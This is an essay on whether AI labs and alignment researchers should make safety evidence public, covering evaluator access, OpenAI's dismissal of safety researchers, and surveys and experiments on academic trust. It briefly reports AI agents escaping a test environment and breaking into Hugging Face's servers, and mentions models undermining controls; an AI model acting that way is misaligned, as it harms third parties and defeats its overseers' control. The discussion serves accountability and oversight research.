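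Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were talking about "auditing" safety before there was much to audit. Companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. An evaluator can confirm that a company reported its score correctly and still not know whether the model is safe. Cotra concluded that the evidence itself should be open, so that more people could work out what it means.

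As a partial answer, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove them false. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to undermine controls during internal use. One clear attempt in the company's records would refute it. The claim that training gave models no incentive to undermine controls is much harder to settle, because researchers disagree about how training shapes a model's goals.

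### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

The dispute followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni worked on the company's own investigation.

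OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

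The three researchers replied with a four-page letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site.

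OpenAI's defence is itself an appeal to unpublished reasons. Employers often have good reasons to keep disciplinary investigations confidential, and dismissed employees have a stake in how people see them, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak may have been authorised to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. OpenAI may also have applied its rules more strictly to people who had embarrassed it.

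Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. Employees who believe that will tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI had sound reasons for all three dismissals. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. OpenAI has not ended that work, and signed a new agreement with METR about five weeks later.

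Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with the company's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company block publication of a true account that exists only in someone's memory. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

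### Auditors and hostile readers

The methods differ in how well they work for arguments and for experimental results.

| Method | Unpublished argument | Unpublished result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential review | Works well if the reader is competent and wants to find a mistake | Works well if reviewers see the raw data and the failed tests |
| Hash commitment | Proves that the argument existed by a certain date, not that it is sound | Proves that nobody changed the report later, not that the test was fair |
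| Registered prediction | Helps only if the argument implies something people can soon observe | Limits selective disclosure if the company could not try the test first |
| Embedded evaluator | Helps little unless the argument depends on company data | Can check the records behind a claim, within the agreed scope |

An auditor compares a claim with records. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because there was a correct count to compare it with. An argument has no such records, and its usual weakness is an assumption that seems obvious to everyone who has read it. For example, the private governance documents that Wei Dai saw took for granted that safe and competitive AI was affordable. An auditor could have confirmed every quotation and date in those documents without noticing that assumption.

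A reviewer who expects an argument to fail is more likely to notice if it does. The Skipjack reviewers were capable, but one of them, Dorothy Denning, was a prominent defender of the Clipper plan, and another, Walter Tuchman, had led IBM's work on DES. Cryptographers who were trying to break the cipher found the attack on 31 rounds.

A critic's agreement is also stronger evidence for everyone else than a sympathetic colleague's. Suppose an outsider gives a secret argument a 0.2 probability of being sound. A sympathetic colleague would endorse it 95 per cent of the time if it were sound and 60 per cent if it weren't, so their endorsement raises the probability only to 0.28. A critic would endorse it just 30 per cent of the time if it were sound, but only 3 per cent if it weren't, so their endorsement raises the probability to 0.71. If the critic remains unconvinced, the probability falls only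 to 0.15, because critics often reject good arguments. An insider with a good argument therefore has much more credibility to gain than to lose by showing it to a critic.

The critic must be able to keep a secret, and an insider may reasonably refuse to show a dangerous idea to someone who has mocked the field for years. But many academics already referee confidential papers and sit on panels that handle classified work, so the danger of publishing an argument is not enough reason to withhold it from all of them.

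## Effects on academics' trust in alignment research

When an insider tells academics that the evidence exists but they can't see it, they may not believe the claim. They may also trust the whole field less, including its published papers. Or they may stay out of the field because they don't want to spend years on a problem that someone may already have solved in private.

These effects can occur separately. A professor can reject a company's claim about one secret test and still assign its published papers to her students. Her distrust of AI companies may even lead her to take up alignment research so that she can check on them. A student who believes everything MIRI says about its secret progress has more reason than a sceptic to choose another thesis topic, because MIRI may already have done the work.

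Academics often have good reason to disbelieve a single claim that rests on unpublished work, since an unsupported assurance may be worth little. They have less reason to distrust a published paper because its authors also have secret work, unless they suspect that the authors publish only what suits them. If academics avoid alignment research altogether, the field loses people who might have found its mistakes.

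### First-hand reports

Most of the evidence that secrecy reduces trust consists of individual reports. Thorstad, for example, continued to doubt the biosecurity estimates after people refused to give him the details. The Effective Altruism Forum post on biosecurity describes a wider loss of trust. Its author quotes a mentor who said that people recommending biosecurity policies could not fully disclose their reasoning, so they could not invite outsiders to examine it. The mentor said this "makes others suspicious" and was already causing a backlash against effective altruists in biosecurity. Someone else told the author about a professor at a leading university who was broadly sympathetic to the movement but couldn't understand how its biosecurity researchers expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss.

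The mentor and the professor are both anonymous, and the professor's view is second-hand. The mentor does blame undisclosed reasoning specifically. But the post's author said that AI alignment, unlike biosecurity, had a thriving online debate, so the post is weak evidence that alignment had the same problem.

The best-known report of AI researchers' reactions to MIRI concerns its communication style more than its secrecy. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on reducing AI risk in case people associated them with MIRI. Open Philanthropy did not say how many researchers had reacted this way, but it had talked to MIRI for years and was explaining a grant to MIRI, so it had little reason to exaggerate.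 MIRI did not begin withholding most of its research until 2018, so that policy cannot have caused the reaction.

It can be hard to tell whether an academic is offended by bad manners or by secrecy. When Yudkowsky told defenders of causal decision theory that he had a better theory and shouldn't need to show it to them, an academic could have taken offence at his tone, his refusal to share the theory, or both.

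Some of the people who responded to MIRI's 2018 policy in the comments on Bensinger's post were considering whether and how to enter the field. Alex Turner, who worried about duplicating MIRI's hidden insights, stayed in the field and in 2022 finished a dissertation on AI systems that seek power. Donald Hobson wanted MIRI to keep posting for newcomers, so that those who later joined it would already have been thinking along the right lines for years. Both worried that secrecy would waste or prevent work by people who trusted MIRI, and neither said that the policy made him trust it less.

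John Maxwell's reply suggests that duplicated work is not entirely wasted. He cited an account of NASA giving three independent teams the same specification for a program, then running all three versions and following the majority when they disagree. One version will have bugs, but all three are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. Maxwell thought independent alignment teams would similarly be unlikely to overlook the same fatal flaw. This only works if someone compares the results, so a team that never shows its research to anyone can't provide the benefit.

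### Whether academics were ever interested

Larks, the charity reviewer, separately complained that by hiding its best work, the field risked looking unproductive and putting off potential researchers. Even without any distrust, a graduate student comparing several fields could see few good alignment results and choose to work on something else.

Ben Pace found it funny that Larks worried in one paragraph that MIRI had no good research and in the next that it was hiding the best research. But the two worries are compatible, because Larks didn't know which was true and either would have been bad.

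Pace's stronger reply was that academics had rarely engaged with MIRI's work when it was open. He remembered that MIRI had prepared many formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field sprang up around them, and that hardly anyone had read or built on them. Those who did engage, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, were mostly already in the LessWrong community, and Pace recalled both saying they didn't see why the approach would work. He did not think outsiders had checked MIRI's research much more before the policy than after it.

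If Pace was right, MIRI had few academic readers to lose. But he relied on memory, and he could not have noticed people who read the papers and never wrote about them. Logical induction is also evidence against his view, since it greatly impressed a leading machine learning researcher who could judge it without relying on MIRI's word. Larks worried about losing results of this kind, and one of them may do more for a field's reputation than many unread papers. Pace himself thought the secrecy was "pretty bad from the perspective of public discourse", and complained that people worried about existential risk had noticed the good reasons for secrecy without planning how public debate would survive it.

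### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys give a better idea of how common distrust is, but less information about its causes. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Among those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies.

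Academics' distrust of AI companies went beyond a general pessimism about institutions. McClain and colleagues found that 56 per cent of university experts and 48 per cent of company experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap for companies was 21 points. Some of that larger gap may come from company employees thinking well of their own employers. The question about companies also concerned responsible behaviour, so a professor could report no confidence in a company and still believe its test results. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 already expressed only moderate trust in most Western technology companies.

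*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger survey of researchers, which 4,260 people answered in June and July 2024. Of these, 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Yet when asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 0.6 per cent of the 3,718 who answered (about 22 people) mentioned a lack of transparency about how developers build or use models. Another 2.1 per cent criticised the control or behaviour of big technology companies.

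Few of these researchers, then, thought of secrecy first, but someone whose main worry was misinformation could also have resented secrecy. O'Donovan and colleagues raised a different concern about secrecy, that as companies take over more AI research, it could become harder to find out what their researchers think.

Neither survey reports how much academics trust alignment organisations such as MIRI or METR, or whether they believe claims based on unpublished results. Both took place in 2024, before most of the disputes over companies' internal results. O'Donovan and colleagues received responses from about 8 per cent of the people they invited, and those who responded may care more than most about AI's effects on society.

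### Experiments on openness

If withholding evidence reduces trust, publishing it should increase trust. Researchers have tested whether this holds for ordinary scientific studies. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 survey of 1,253 American adults in which 68 per cent said that it matters to them, when deciding whether to believe a finding, that the scientists make their data and methods available. In a 2023 survey described in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 70 per cent thought scientists would probably not publish a finding that ran against the interests of the organisation running the study.

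It is less clear whether openness increases people's trust in particular studies. In *Open science and public trust in science* (2022), Rosman and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Germany. According to ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, 74 per cent said they trust findings more when researchers publish the underlying data. The team then had 588 other people read summaries of invented studies, and some of the summaries mentioned open practices. Openness again seemed to increase trust, but less consistently. SIPS's *Trust in (open) science* (2025), a conference summary of research in Austria, notes that earlier experiments had found no effect on trust in specific studies. People may know too little about open science to value it, a possible explanation that the Austrian team investigated in a survey of 276 people.

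Only two of the experiments included researchers. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020) describes one, in which academics in psychology read about an invented experiment on caffeine and rated their trust in it from 1 to 9. Some read that the researcher had posted a detailed plan online before starting, others that a journal had reviewed and accepted the plan, and the rest that the paper mentioned no earlier plan.

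Among all 654 people who finished, trust averaged about 4.9 without a plan, 5.3 with a posted plan and 5.2 with a reviewed one. The standard deviation of individual ratings was about 1.8, so the averages with a plan were only about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Field and colleagues had decided in advance to analyse only people who correctly answered questions about what they had read. This left 209 people, too few to tell whether the plans had any effect. The result for the whole sample was also ambiguous.

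In the groups that read about a posted plan, 89 per cent failed the check. Field and colleagues acknowledged that the questions may have been confusing. Academics may also approve of openness without paying much attention to it. Of the 545 who gave an opinion on such plans, 263 called them great or useful and only 8 thought they were a bad idea.

The other experiment, *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (Schneider et al., 2022), made openness more visible by using the badges that journals give to papers for practices such as sharing data. It showed 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public papers that had earned the badges, papers that had visibly failed to earn them, or papers with no badges at all. The badges affected trust as expected among the student teachers and scientists. Among the public, papers that had earned badges were trusted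 no more than papers with none, but visibly failing to earn them still reduced trust. An insider who says "we have data and can't show you" is most like the paper that visibly failed to earn its badges, because the reader can't overlook the missing evidence.

Two papers suggest that publishing more would not win everyone over. Rosman and colleagues found no evidence that openness offset the distrust people feel when a private company funds the research. If academics distrust AI companies mainly because of their financial interests, publishing the data may not help much. In *There is a cost to being honest about science* (2025), the philosopher Byron Hyde warns that some openness makes people trust science less. An AI company that disclosed 19 failed tests along with its one success would probably lose some trust. It would deserve to, because its earlier reputation depended on readers not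 knowing about the failures.

*Provide proactive reproducible analysis transparency with every publication* argues that companies that withheld findings about tobacco smoke and global warming undermined trust in industry-funded research generally. It offers no measurements, and those companies hid evidence of harm, which is much worse than delaying a paper. Still, one organisation's secrecy, once discovered, could plausibly affect how academics see everyone else's work.

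### An experiment that would isolate the effect

No published study seems to have isolated how appeals to unpublished reasons affect academics' trust. The experiments on openness come closest, but their participants could read the study they were judging, and nobody in that study was using hidden evidence to answer a critic.

A suitable experiment would show machine learning academics a short dispute in plain language. A professor argues from published tests that a safety method will fail on large models, and a company researcher replies that it works. Only one sentence of the reply would vary between participants.

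| What the company researcher offers in support | What this version is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the denial | Gives a baseline |
| Results in a published paper, with a link | Measures the effect of evidence that academics can inspect |
| Unpublished results, with no reason for withholding them | Measures the effect of the appeal itself |
| Unpublished results, withheld because they could help attackers | Shows whether giving a reason makes a difference |

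Before and after reading the reply, participants would estimate how likely it is that the method works. They would then rate an unrelated published alignment paper, which would show whether any distrust had extended to other work. Finally, they could make a small but real commitment by signing up to review alignment papers.

The experiment would need about 250 people in each group, or 1,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, the size Field and colleagues saw for posted plans. If 68 per cent of participants failed the attention check, as in that study, the experiment would need to recruit just over 3,100. O'Donovan and colleagues collected more usable answers than that, so the experiment is feasible.

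The most interesting comparison would be between the bare denial and the unexplained appeal. If insiders are more likely to claim unpublished support when they are right, the appeal should leave academics slightly more confident in the method than the bare denial does. If it leaves them less confident, they are treating the appeal as a bad sign.

One short exchange couldn't show whether years of secrecy keep people out of a field. Researchers could study that by following graduate students considering alignment, or by counting how often academics outside MIRI's circle cited its work before and after 2018. The citation count would be hard to interpret because deep learning was also drawing attention away from MIRI's kind of mathematics in those years.

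### Other reasons for academics' distance

Secrecy is one of several possible explanations for why many academics keep their distance from alignment research. Another is jargon. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that measured 111 AI experts' familiarity with the field's ideas and their reactions to its arguments. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms. Unfamiliar language may have put them off, but people who were already worried also had more reason to learn it.

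Career incentives and money probably also discourage academics from working on alignment. An academic needs publishable results in a recognised subject, and MIRI's research rarely fitted into one. Studying the most capable models requires computing power and access that few universities have. These obstacles would remain even if alignment organisations published everything they knew.

Many academics also disagree with alignment researchers about which risks matter most. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 3.4 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry and 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 10.6 per cent named malicious use. Among people who thought AGI was inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent about hype, compared with 1 per cent and 10 per cent of those who did not. Each respondent could choose only one greatest worry,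 so the others may still take the danger seriously. In the survey of 111 experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Disagreement on substance is the best-supported explanation for academics' doubts, because those doubts persisted where secrecy played no part. The academics who reviewed MIRI's finished papers in 2016 had the full text and were mostly unimpressed. Daniel Dewey had even seen the unpublished result and still doubted the approach. Secrecy can prolong a disagreement it didn't cause, because an academic who finds the published case weak will probably need to see something new before changing their mind.
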